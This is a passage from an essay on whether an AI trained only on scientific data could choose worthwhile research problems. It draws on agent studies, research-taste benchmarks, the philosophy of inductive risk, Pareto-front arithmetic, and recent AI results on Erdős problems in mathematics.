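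Station recovered 62.7 per cent of the withheld findings on average, while the other systems tested recovered between about 14 and 21 per cent. The models' training data may have included some of the papers, but the other systems ran on the same models, so memory alone would not explain the gap. The measure does not count discoveries that the original researchers missed.

The agents still had to choose which smaller questions to pursue, and they did worst at this. They recovered 75.8 per cent of the findings about planning but only 41.9 per cent in a task that required them to train their own networks and decide what to examine. In that task, they often tried to improve the networks' memory, which produced a clear score, whereas the original paper had explained how the networks forget. Du and Chung call this the streetlight effect, after the habit of searching where it is easiest to look.

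Two additions to Station reduced the problem. A supervising agent made the others commit to a direction for a fixed period, and a prompt every 50 rounds made each agent reassess its work. When Du and Chung removed both, recovery in the planning task fell from 75.8 to 57.9 per cent. They removed the two together, so we don't know how much each contributed. The commitment rule requires no knowledge of people, so a science-only AI could use it. The reassessment prompts often instructed an agent to take the viewpoint of a human researcher in the field, which requires a model of people.

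They also asked an author of the planning paper to rate 24 of the agents' proposals that fell outside the paper's own findings. The author gave 75 per cent of them 1 or 2 out of 5 and said they focused on minor details that would reveal little about the main question. These ratings come from one person who had already chosen a different approach to the subject, and Chung is himself one of the paper's authors. But a larger study found a similar pattern.

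Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes 936 agents that worked for 12 weeks on broad themes chosen by people. The agents chose the hypotheses and designs. In a blind comparison, their studies scored higher than recent human preprints on experimental rigour but lower on novelty and significance. The researchers judged that 89 per cent of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 20 per cent of the agents' studies. Without direction, the agents concentrated on small models and slight variations on existing benchmarks.

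Research taste, the skill of judging which questions, ideas or experiments will prove worthwhile, has parts that can improve at different speeds. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) fixed the research problem in advance and tested only how well a model designed and interpreted experiments. It measured how much computing a model needed to match the best attempt by a human expert on each of eight tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts with less than half the computing, a multiplier of 2.3, although the plausible range runs from 1.15 to 4.37. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, the political economists Andy Hall and Andy Myers (2026) report that in their own subject the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

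### Telling good proposals from bad ones

Choosing a question requires at least the ability to recognise a good one. *TASTE*, an Anthropic benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests this by asking a model to pick which of two AI safety research proposals a safety researcher preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers to each question, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. The benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart.

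Researchers who had not taken part in the relevant discussion agreed with these preferences 77 per cent of the time, which is the benchmark's estimate of expert performance. The models scored close to 50 per cent, about what guessing would achieve.

| Release of model | Scores (per cent) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to February 2026 | Haiku 4.5: 56, Opus 4.5: 54, Opus 4.6: 45, Sonnet 4.6: 56, Gemini 3.1 Pro: 41 | 50 |
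| April and May 2026 | Opus 4.7: 49, Gemini 3.5 Flash: 56, Qwen3.7-Max: 52, Opus 4.8: 55 | 53 |
| June 2026 | Fable 5: 60, GLM 5.2: 46, Sonnet 5: 52 | 53 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna: 48 each, Grok 4.5: 58, Muse Spark 1.1: 51, Kimi K3: 59, Opus 5: 51 | 52 |

Only Fable 5 did better than chance, and only narrowly. The averages barely changed over ten months, though the same companies' models improved a great deal at other work. By contrast, models trained on citations pick the more cited of two papers more than 80 per cent of the time. Their task may be easier, since a finished paper's title and abstract may reveal more than a proposal does, and a whole field's citations may be easier to predict than one person's verdict.

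With 92 pairs, though, a model that guessed would score between about 40 and 60 per cent, so the test could miss a modest skill. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences. All the proposals came from a single model, which probably made them more alike than proposals from different people would be.

Some of the errors had little to do with judging research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, removing that question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points.

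The experts' disagreements bear more directly on whether choosing problems requires understanding human purposes. Before discussion and filtering, their preferences agreed only 53 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions and traced 23 per cent of the disagreements to different technical expectations, such as whether a technique would work on new cases. Another 21 per cent arose because researchers valued or combined importance, tractability and novelty differently. More knowledge of the subject might settle the technical disagreements, but the second group is about how much weight to give each quality, as in the invented example of three problems.

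The main version of the test also explicitly measures human modelling, because its prompt tells the model to predict a particular researcher's taste, "not your own". Some models did better and others worse on a second version, which asked for their own judgement.

Another way to test taste is to check whether a model proposes what scientists go on to do. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature as it stood in 2025, and compared them with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human communities in both the papers they cited and the ideas they stated. But like Science4Cast, the test scores models on agreement with scientists, so a model would lose marks for proposing a better question than any that scientists pursued in 2026.

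### What the laboratories say

The companies that build today's AI systems said in 2026 that people still choose the research problems. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* describes how far AI has taken over the company's own research. It claims that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals. It lists "choosing which problems matter" among the things people still do better, for now. Axios covered the essay on 4 June 2026 in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*.

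The essay's main example divided the work in the same way. People chose the problem, which was whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and wrote the scoring rubric. Claude agents then closed 97 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible performance, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers over about a week.

Anthropic reports progress on smaller choices. It collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Its best model in November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and its best in April 2026 did so 64 per cent of the time. The company says this is not a like-for-like comparison, because it deliberately picked moments when the human choice left room for improvement. A Claude model also did the judging. Anthropic suggests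 that research taste may be another capability that AI systems lack at first and later acquire. TasteVal is consistent with this, but the scores on TASTE are not yet.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (16 June 2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which people used Claude for programming. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

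On 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. In the same announcement, it said that people set its research priorities. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text OpenAI's agents produced in August.

These statements describe who makes the decisions but don't show whether the agents could make them. People may keep the decisions for themselves because the agents are bad at making them or because people prefer to, and the share of text spent on planning would look the same in either case. A company also has reason to assure the public that people remain in charge, though it has reason to advertise its models' abilities too.

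The people who run AI laboratories choose fields of research for human reasons, such as curiosity and commercial advantage, that don't come from the agents. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told The Economist that he wanted "to understand what's going on here in the universe", and that practical uses were almost secondary. According to the magazine, the laboratories' main reason for doing science is probably that it improves their models.

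### What a sentence of direction relies on

All these systems learned from human writing, so their successes are weak evidence of what a science-only AI could do. When Fujimura's instructions mentioned societal problems, the agent thought of drinking water, disasters, food, energy and health without anyone listing them. In Shah's terms, the instruction contained few bits about what people want, but it prompted the model to use many more that it already had. A science-only AI would lack those bits, so somebody would have to tell it that people drink the water, which chemicals harm them and at what concentration. Supplying those facts is much of the work of posing the problem.

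The failures are somewhat more informative. The agent that chose the birthday problem had read as much about human needs as the one that chose drinking water, so that knowledge did not lead it to an important question unprompted. This was one short run with no procedure for choosing, and a longer one might have gone better. But Station's agents had hundreds of rounds and a good question to start from, and they also spent much of their effort on details that a specialist thought unimportant.

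A science-only AI would not necessarily do worse in every respect. The streetlight effect comes from preferring questions with a clear score, and an agent could have that preference whether or not it knew anything about people. Rules such as Station's commitment period might correct it in both kinds of system. Fujimura's reviewers and Du and Chung's specialist identified a harder problem, which is deciding whether an answer would matter. To address it, these studies tried a written description of a good question and a prompt to think like a human researcher. A science-only AI could not follow the prompt, and it could apply the description only where doing so did not depend on knowing which decisions people face.

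## If people set the mission, do the smaller choices still depend on human values?

A mission such as "find a better battery" leaves someone to decide which part of the battery to work on, which property to improve, how to test the results, how much evidence is enough and when to stop. If these decisions are purely technical, a science-only AI might be able to make them without its own view of what matters, because people supplied one when they set the mission. If the decisions depend on what people want, the AI will have to ask them or guess.

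### From "better" to a property

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the search for solid-state battery electrolytes as its running example. An electrolyte carries ions, which are charged atoms, between a battery's two electrodes. In most lithium batteries it is a flammable liquid, and a solid one could be safer. A developer might ask a system for the solid with the highest ionic conductivity, the one that ions move through most easily. But the material also has to remain stable where it touches the electrodes, and it has to be practical to make in bulk. People may also care whether it can be recycled and how it affects the environment. Putting conductivity ahead of these concerns is a human choice that the system inherits. MatterGen, for instance, can generate candidate materials to fit a specified property, but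 its users have to choose the property.

Much of the decision about which bottleneck to attack is technical. If every known solid electrolyte cracked within a week, nobody would object to working on the cracks. But the most important bottleneck often depends on what the battery is for. A pacemaker manufacturer needs a battery that lasts for years and will pay a lot for it, while the maker of a cheap scooter needs a low price. An electrolyte that contains a rare metal might be excellent for the pacemaker and useless for the scooter, and the goal "find a better battery" doesn't specify which use people had in mind.

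GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, predicted 2.2 million new crystals by searching for structures that met a computable standard of stability. Bisht and colleagues report that when Cheetham and Seshadri assessed the proposals in 2024 for novelty, practical usefulness and whether chemists could make them, the overwhelming majority failed at least one test. The system had done what its developers asked, but their objective left out other things people want from a new material.

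Objectives also change as the work goes on. If a material conducts much worse in the laboratory than in the simulation, the material may be poor, or the simulation may rest on a wrong idea of how ions move through it. A system rewarded only for agreement between simulation and experiment might discard the material, while a researcher might decide that correcting the simulation is now more valuable.

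### How much evidence is enough?

Few philosophers deny that values guide the choice of problems, but many used to hold that this choice comes before science proper and that values have no place in the work that follows. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists also make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

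Philosophers call the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. If correct decisions cost nothing, the rule that minimises the expected cost of mistakes is to accept a hypothesis when

probability that it is true > A ÷ (A + R)

where A is the cost of accepting it if it is false and R is the cost of rejecting it if it is true. If the two mistakes are equally bad, a probability just above 50 per cent is enough. If wrongly calling an electrolyte fireproof is 99 times worse than wrongly calling it a fire risk, the probability has to exceed 99 per cent. The evidence supplies the probability, but A and R depend on what people stand to lose.

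The same trade-off arises whenever a machine screens candidates. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 candidate electrolytes are good, and the machine can use either of two cut-offs to decide which ones a laboratory should make.

| Cut-off | Good candidates passed | Bad candidates passed | Laboratory attempts per good candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: misses 20% of the good, passes 5% of the bad | 80 | 495 | 7.2 |
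| Strict: misses 40% of the good, passes 1% of the bad | 60 | 99 | 2.7 |

The lenient cut-off finds 20 more good electrolytes but requires 416 more attempts. A science-only AI could work this out, but it couldn't work out whether the extra electrolytes are worth the effort, which depends on how badly people need them and what else the laboratory could be doing. Using a conventional cut-off doesn't avoid the judgement. Rudner quotes a textbook that lists three commonly used significance levels, including 5 per cent, and says there is "nothing sacred" about them.

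### Reporting probabilities instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires values, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus, which a physician might want for children and a vet for pet monkeys. If the evidence makes the batch 98 per cent likely to be safe, it might be reasonable for the vet to use it and for the physician to refuse. A scientist who declared it safe or unsafe would serve one of them badly. Jeffrey would have the scientist give both of them the probability and let each weigh the consequences. He thought this even more important for laws of nature, which people use for so many purposes that no single judgment of how bad an error would be fits them all.

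This arrangement would suit a science-only AI very well, because it could report probabilities without knowing who would use them or why. But Rudner had already objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 98 per cent is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 98 per cent. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept that hypothesis any more than others, though he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that physics books state Maxwell's equations as laws, with no probability attached. Rudner's objection seems to narrow Jeffrey's proposal without defeating it, because mistaking 97 per cent for 98 usually does much less harm than declaring a dangerous vaccine safe.

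A more damaging answer is that values affect the data used to calculate the probability. Douglas (2000) argues this in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, using studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they fed rats dioxin for two years, then examined the females' livers for tumours. Pathologists re-examined the same slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and the tumour count was different each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 could not agree on how to classify the growths, so they voted.

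A pathologist who treats every doubtful growth as harmless will raise few false alarms but will probably make dioxin look safer than it is. Treating them all as cancer will probably make it look more dangerous than it is, and industry may pay for unnecessary regulation. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally help, since any bias would then affect all the groups alike. That was impossible here because the two higher doses had visibly damaged the liver, and most of the doubtful growths were in those groups. After the 1990 reading, the state of Maine relaxed its limits on dioxin. Officials who received only a final probability would not have known that it depended on how pathologists had classified the doubtful slides.

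The interpretation was also open to dispute. Rats on the lowest dose had no significant excess of tumours, which could mean either that small doses are harmless or that the study was too small to detect the harm. Each group contained only 50 female rats, so if the lowest dose caused cancer in an extra 1 per cent, it would add an average of only half a case per group. Countries that assumed a safe threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that assumed no safe threshold, such as the United States.

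Jeffrey's defenders could answer that pathologists should record how likely each growth is to be malignant instead of assigning it to a category. People would find this tedious, but a machine could do it for every slide and carry the uncertainty through to the final figure. It could also run the calculation with and without a threshold and report both results. A science-only AI could therefore follow Jeffrey's advice much further than the scientists he was writing about.

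The machine would still have to decide what evidence to collect. According to Douglas, a two-year cancer study of 200 rats cost about $3 million, and only a larger or more accurate study would reduce both false positives and false negatives. Whoever decides to stop at 200 rats is therefore also deciding how large a danger the study could miss. The choice of which animals or people to test also affects which dangers go unnoticed. If a drug trial includes only healthy men, it will provide little evidence about the risk to pregnant women, even if the machine reports its uncertainty honestly.

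Philosophers have not settled the dispute. Gregor Betz defended value-free justification using the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and a reply, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, argues that the panel still has to "translate" its claims. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument was flawed, but rebuilds it to show that scientists who advise governments cannot avoid value judgements. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, offers a new defence of Jeffrey. Whoever is right, the practical lesson for a science-only AI is much the same. Reporting probabilities removes some value judgements from the machine's work, but people still have to decide which errors and populations matter enough to justify gathering more evidence.

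### Returning every undominated option

The machine could avoid weighing objectives against each other by returning every option that might be best under some set of preferences. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Nobody who cares only about those objectives has a reason to choose a dominated option, so the machine can discard it without knowing how much each objective matters, and people then choose from the rest.

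The drawback is the number of options left. Suppose n candidates have independent random scores, with no ties, on each of d objectives. The expected number of undominated candidates, E(n, d), is

E(n, 1) = 1

E(n, d) = E(1, d−1)/1 + E(2, d−1)/2 + … + E(n, d−1)/n

The formula comes from ranking the candidates on one objective, from best to worst. Only a higher-ranked candidate that also beats the k-th on every other objective can dominate it. The k-th candidate is therefore undominated if no other candidate in the top k dominates it on the remaining d−1 objectives. Each of those k candidates is equally likely to be undominated on those objectives, so the k-th has a chance of E(k, d−1)/k. Adding these chances for every k gives the formula. With three candidates and two objectives, it gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.8.

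| Objectives | Expected undominated options among 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 48.7 |
| 4 | 164.7 |
| 5 | 426.3 |

With two objectives, a person could study the whole list in an afternoon. With five, the machine removes about 96 per cent of the candidates but leaves nearly all of the hard choices to the person. Someone who compared each remaining option with the best one so far would make about 425 comparisons, weighing five properties each time. At ten minutes per comparison, that would take about 71 hours.

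Many of the survivors would be poor choices as well. If conductivity is one of the five objectives, about 103 of the 426 would rank in the bottom half of all candidates on conductivity. They stay on the list because no other candidate beats them on all five objectives. Real properties are seldom independent. If improving one tends to worsen another, the list gets longer, and if good properties tend to go together, it gets shorter.

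The method also depends on which objectives people list. If they mention only conductivity and stability, the most recyclable of the 10,000 candidates has about one chance in a thousand of being among the undominated options. An inaccurate prediction can also eliminate a good material. An option is undominated only relative to the candidates the machine generated. When Bisht and colleagues asked language models for new hypotheses in materials science, using ten models instead of one raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6. They worry that such models would keep proposing the same familiar families of electrolyte.

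### Constraints, weights and checkpoints

People can shorten the list by stating constraints, such as a minimum conductivity or a maximum price. If they accept only the top tenth for conductivity in the five-objective example, the expected number of undominated options falls from 426 to about 157. The machine learns very little about people from constraints, which suits a science-only AI. But someone has to choose the limits, often before knowing what is possible, and a limit can rule out a material that narrowly misses it but is excellent in every other way. People may also forget to state a requirement, a problem Kumar and Garrabrant raised about any explicit objective.

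Fixed weights reduce the list further, to a single winner, but people must first decide how much each property matters. A plain weighted sum can also rule out sensible compromises. Suppose one electrolyte scores 10 for conductivity and 0 for recyclability, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both, so none dominates another. With equal weights, the two extremes score 5 and the compromise scores 4. Any other weights raise one extreme's score and leave the compromise at 4, so it never wins, even though many people would prefer it. Other scoring formulas could select it, but people would have to choose the formula.

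Checkpoints let people make these judgements as they arise. The machine stops at agreed points and reports what it has found, and people decide how to go on. This handles changing objectives best, but it takes up people's time. Khosrowi doubts that institutions could enforce such a division of labour, because researchers who want quick publications or funding have an incentive to accept a system's recommendations without much reflection. The machine also learns a little about people from each decision, as it does from a list of posed problems.

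Keeping people involved is not enough if they don't make the value judgements. Bisht and colleagues recommend using AI as a "co-scientist", meaning that people keep at least one of four tasks: specifying the problem, operating the instruments, carrying out the experiments and interpreting the results. A team that only operated the instruments would meet that definition without making any of the value judgements. If a machine ran thousands of studies like Dow's, people could not rule on every doubtful slide. They would do better to set a general policy for doubtful cases and have the machine flag whenever a different policy would change the conclusion.

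### Subproblems that carry little value content

Some subproblems hardly depend on human values. Douglas accepts that scientists can ignore the social consequences of error when they are almost certain to be right, or when a mistake would affect nothing outside their research. Her example of the second case is research on how beams of atoms keep their wave-like properties. She adds that such work is becoming a minority, and that the consequences of error in some useful research are hard to foresee.

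A rough way to sort subproblems is to ask whether two people who agree on the facts but want different things, such as someone who makes pacemakers and someone who makes scooters, would want the work done differently.

| Subproblem | Would the two makers want it done differently? |
|---|---|
| Measure the energy a lithium ion needs to move between two sites in a crystal | No, except perhaps in how precise the figure should be |
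| Find which simulation best predicts measured conductivity | Hardly, if both will use the same range of materials |
| Decide how many charging cycles a test should cover | Yes, because riders recharge a scooter's battery hundreds of times, while most pacemakers run on a single charge |
| Decide what failure rate is acceptable | Yes, because a failure could kill a patient |

Finding a missing physical constant involves few value judgments because there is one right answer and both makers want it. People's purposes affect which constant is worth measuring and how precisely, but not what the number is. A science-only AI could take on many subproblems of this kind given only the mission.

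The machine could do some of the sorting itself. If people gave it a list of objectives without weights, it could try many sets of weights and see whether its next step changed. It could carry on unless the step changed, in which case it could stop and ask. It would not need to know which weights people prefer. But this method would miss any value that people had left off the list, so a machine told only about conductivity, price and lifespan would not stop to ask about a toxic ingredient.

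## How much can a system discover if people pose every problem?

If a science-only AI cannot reliably choose important problems, people can pose them for the AI to solve. AI systems have already done some of their most valuable scientific work this way, but the approach would have limits even if the AI could solve every problem it was given.

### Covering everything instead of choosing

Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Biologists had long wanted to predict the shape from the order of the molecules in the chain, because measuring it takes labour-intensive methods such as X-ray crystallography (Jedlička, 2026, *Quo Vadis?*). They scored predictions in a regular contest, where the organisers gave each team the chains of proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published, then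 compared the team's answers with the measurements. When DeepMind built AlphaFold, people had therefore already supplied the question, a way to score answers and a large public collection of proteins with known shapes.

AlphaFold is the best evidence of what a science-only AI could do with problems people pose, since it learned from protein data rather than human prose. Its developers then ran it on nearly all known proteins, so nobody had to decide which ones were important enough to predict.

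Whether choosing problems well matters depends on what each answer costs. As an invented example, suppose that out of a million proteins, knowing the shapes of 1,000 would be worth $50,000 each and the rest nothing. If each shape costs $10,000 to measure, measuring them all would cost $10 billion and return $50 million. A laboratory would break even only if one in five of the proteins it picked were useful, which is 200 times better than picking at random. If predicting a shape costs $1, predicting all million costs $1 million, well below the $50 million return, so nobody needs to pick well.

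This works only if people can list every possible case, ask the same question about each one and get each answer cheaply. Mathematical statements fail the first condition, because there are infinitely many of them and nearly all are dull. Drug trials fail the last because they are expensive. People also have to want the answers, and they didn't want most of the crystals GNoME predicted. Even with AlphaFold, biologists decide which of the predicted protein shapes to study.

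### Open problems in mathematics

Developers can also give a system a whole list of open problems and see which ones it solves. The most popular list consists of problems posed by Paul Erdős, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. The site had 1,217 problems in September, of which 652 were unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

The most famous result so far concerns a question Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points has 180 such pairs, and he found arrangements with more. He conjectured that the number of pairs could exceed n only by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved this by showing that, for some fixed δ above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets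 of n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Noga Alon calls the problem one of the best known in combinatorics and its solution "an outstanding achievement". *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a Lean version of the proof that assumes only two earlier results without proving them.

In a statement quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI said it had evaluated the model on a collection of Erdős problems. The company did not single out this one in advance, so the announcement doesn't show how often such attempts fail.

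Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tried to measure this in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom picked 68 of the open problems for their interest and difficulty, choosing only those whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He admits that every mathematician would produce a different list, and seven of his problems concern Sidon sets, which he particularly likes. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write a proof or disproof that Lean accepted. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

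The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. The team then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. In total, the attempts cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solved problem. Astra solved one problem in all six of its attempts and another in all four, but 172 attempts at 56 of the others failed. Trying the whole list was therefore a way to find out which problems Astra could solve.

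One of the five was probably the oldest open Erdős problem, dating from 1931. It asks how small the largest number in a set can be if every selection from the set has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no such fraction exists.

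The count had risen to 17 of the 68 by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which includes solutions by anyone and by any method. Many of the new solutions came from OpenAI, which published 722 manuscripts on 6 October.

Those manuscripts cover 372 groups of results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published the results it judged significant. If each group answers one of those problems, the company published answers to about 9 per cent of them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports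 that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error in one manuscript that affected two others, and reports that OpenAI revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs that nobody has checked in Lean will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

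A Lean proof does not remove every doubt. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge of OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The team found that the Lean proof does not match the paper published with it. Hansen still thinks the Lean version solves the problem, and OpenAI says the models may have found two different proofs.

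It is also unclear whether people posed all of OpenAI's problems. Infobae reports that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians doubted anyone at the company would have thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. If the mathematicians are right, part of the release is evidence about how a model chooses problems, though only a model that learned from human writing and whose outputs people selected.

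Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, instead asked mathematicians for questions from their own research that they had solved but never published. Expert referees graded the answers of four AI systems without knowing which system had written each. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system gave an acceptable answer. The systems did best when a problem resembled published results, and none made real progress on the metric geometry problem.

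| Test | Who chose the problems | Problems tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, second batch | Mathematicians, from their own research | 10 | 7 solved by at least one system |
| FrontierMath Erdős, $300 per attempt | Bloom | 68 | 2 solved by Astra |
| FrontierMath Erdős, all of Epoch AI's attempts | Bloom | 68 | 5 solved by Astra |
| OpenAI's October release | OpenAI, perhaps with help from its model | About 4,000 | 372 groups of results, partly checked |

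These results show that posed problems can lead to important discoveries. They are weaker evidence about a science-only AI, since all the models learned from human text, and Epoch AI's agent could also consult 476,000 mathematics papers. However, checking a proof in Lean requires no information about people beyond the problem itself, so a system that learned only from formal proofs could attempt the same list.

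### If solving became free

Besides solving problems, people choose and state them, check the answers and work out what they mean. If solving takes a share p of the work and becomes s times faster while everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

Suppose, for illustration, that solving takes 60 per cent of the work. If a system did all the solving, people would still have to do the other 40 per cent, so the same people could complete at most 2.5 times as many problems (1 ÷ 0.4). The table gives the increase in output for other assumptions.

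| Solving becomes | Solving is 30% of the work | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 1.4 times | 2.2 times | 5.3 times |
| 100 times faster | 1.4 times | 2.5 times | 9.2 times |
| Free | 1.4 times | 2.5 times | 10 times |

Once solving is fast, the share of research work that goes into posing problems matters far more than the speed of solving them. Nobody has measured that share well, and it must vary a great deal between fields.

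The calculation assumes that the work other than solving stays the same, but AI could make it larger or smaller. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), expects AI to produce proofs faster than people can check them, write them up readably and absorb them into the subject, which he calls "proof indigestion". In the 60 per cent example, suppose that 10 of the remaining 40 units of work are choosing and stating problems, and 30 are checking and absorbing the answers. If machine proofs take people twice as long to check and absorb, the remaining work grows to 70 units, and output rises by a factor of only 1.4 even though solving takes no time. If software instead does 15 of the 30 units, the remaining work falls to 25 units and output quadruples.

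A science-only AI might do well at checking proofs, because checking a proof in Lean doesn't require knowing who will read it. Explaining a proof is harder. Tao points out that a human author's hesitations, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, show readers where the difficulty lies, while AI writing often dwells on trivial steps and hurries through the interesting ones. A system with no model of its readers would be even worse at judging what they find difficult. One mathematician told Infobae's sources that a colleague could not understand OpenAI's paper on one of his favourite problems.

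The ceiling matters less when people can use an answer without understanding it. A biologist can look up a protein's shape without knowing how AlphaFold predicted it, and a farmer doesn't need to know how a catalyst works. The 2.5 also counts all problems equally. If solving took no time or effort, people could attempt problems they would previously have considered hopeless, and a single success might be worth more than a hundred ordinary ones.

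### Which problems get posed

A posed problem needs a way to recognise a solution, which restricts what people can ask. Adamczewski and Bloom describe two earlier collections of open problems, most of which require something a computer can check directly, such as a graph with certain properties. Most problems in research mathematics require a proof of a general statement, so they don't fit that form. Requiring a Lean proof allows many more problems, but someone must be able to state them with the definitions in Mathlib or a few short additions.

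The test can also reject a valuable answer. If a model proved that one of the 68 conjectures implies a famous unsolved one, mathematicians might consider that almost a final answer, but the model would get no credit. People could change the test to accept this kind of answer, but only after thinking of it.

The restriction is tighter outside mathematics. A material's conductivity is easy to score, but it is much harder to score whether a theory has clarified a subject. Du and Chung's agents drifted towards whatever produced a clear score, and people who write lists of problems for machines have a similar incentive to choose ones that are easy to score.

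The choice of tests may affect science more widely. In *How Artificial Intelligence Steers the Course of Science*, Spelda and Stritecky (2026) argue that developers use public benchmarks to improve their models, so the models improve most in the areas that benchmarks cover, and scientists get more help in those areas than in others. A question can therefore be a valid test and still push science in a poor direction. They want reviewers to consider both validity and the effect on science's direction when deciding which problems to admit to a benchmark, and to prefer benchmarks on which a model's score is hard to predict from its scores elsewhere. A new algebra test that ranks models in the same order as five existing tests adds little variety.

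This argument is about how general-purpose models develop, and the size of the effect is an open question. The effect would probably be stronger for a science-only AI, because it would depend on posed problems for both direction and evaluation. If its training set contained thousands of problems about proteins and a few about soil, it would become a better tool for protein scientists, who would then have more reason to pose problems for it.

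### Questions that need new concepts

People cannot pose a question before they have the concepts to state it. Abouzaid and colleagues say that finding interesting conjectures, and the right definitions and frameworks for approaching them, is at least as important as proving them. They tested only proofs because they had no concrete proposal for testing the rest. Adamczewski and Bloom say their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. Gangloff's features were much worse at recognising good definitions than good theorems.

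But solving a problem can involve posing others. Someone who proves a hard theorem usually has to find a series of smaller statements that lead to it, and the mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, says finding them is often much harder than proving them. A machine that solves a posed problem may therefore invent concepts, and it can judge them by whether they help solve the problem, without any knowledge of people. So far there is little evidence that AI does this. Adamczewski and Bloom say that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that experts may need time to tell whether one contains a significant new idea. Bloom found it more natural to restate Astra's answer to the 1931 problem in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), so a person supplied the concept that made that proof easier to follow.

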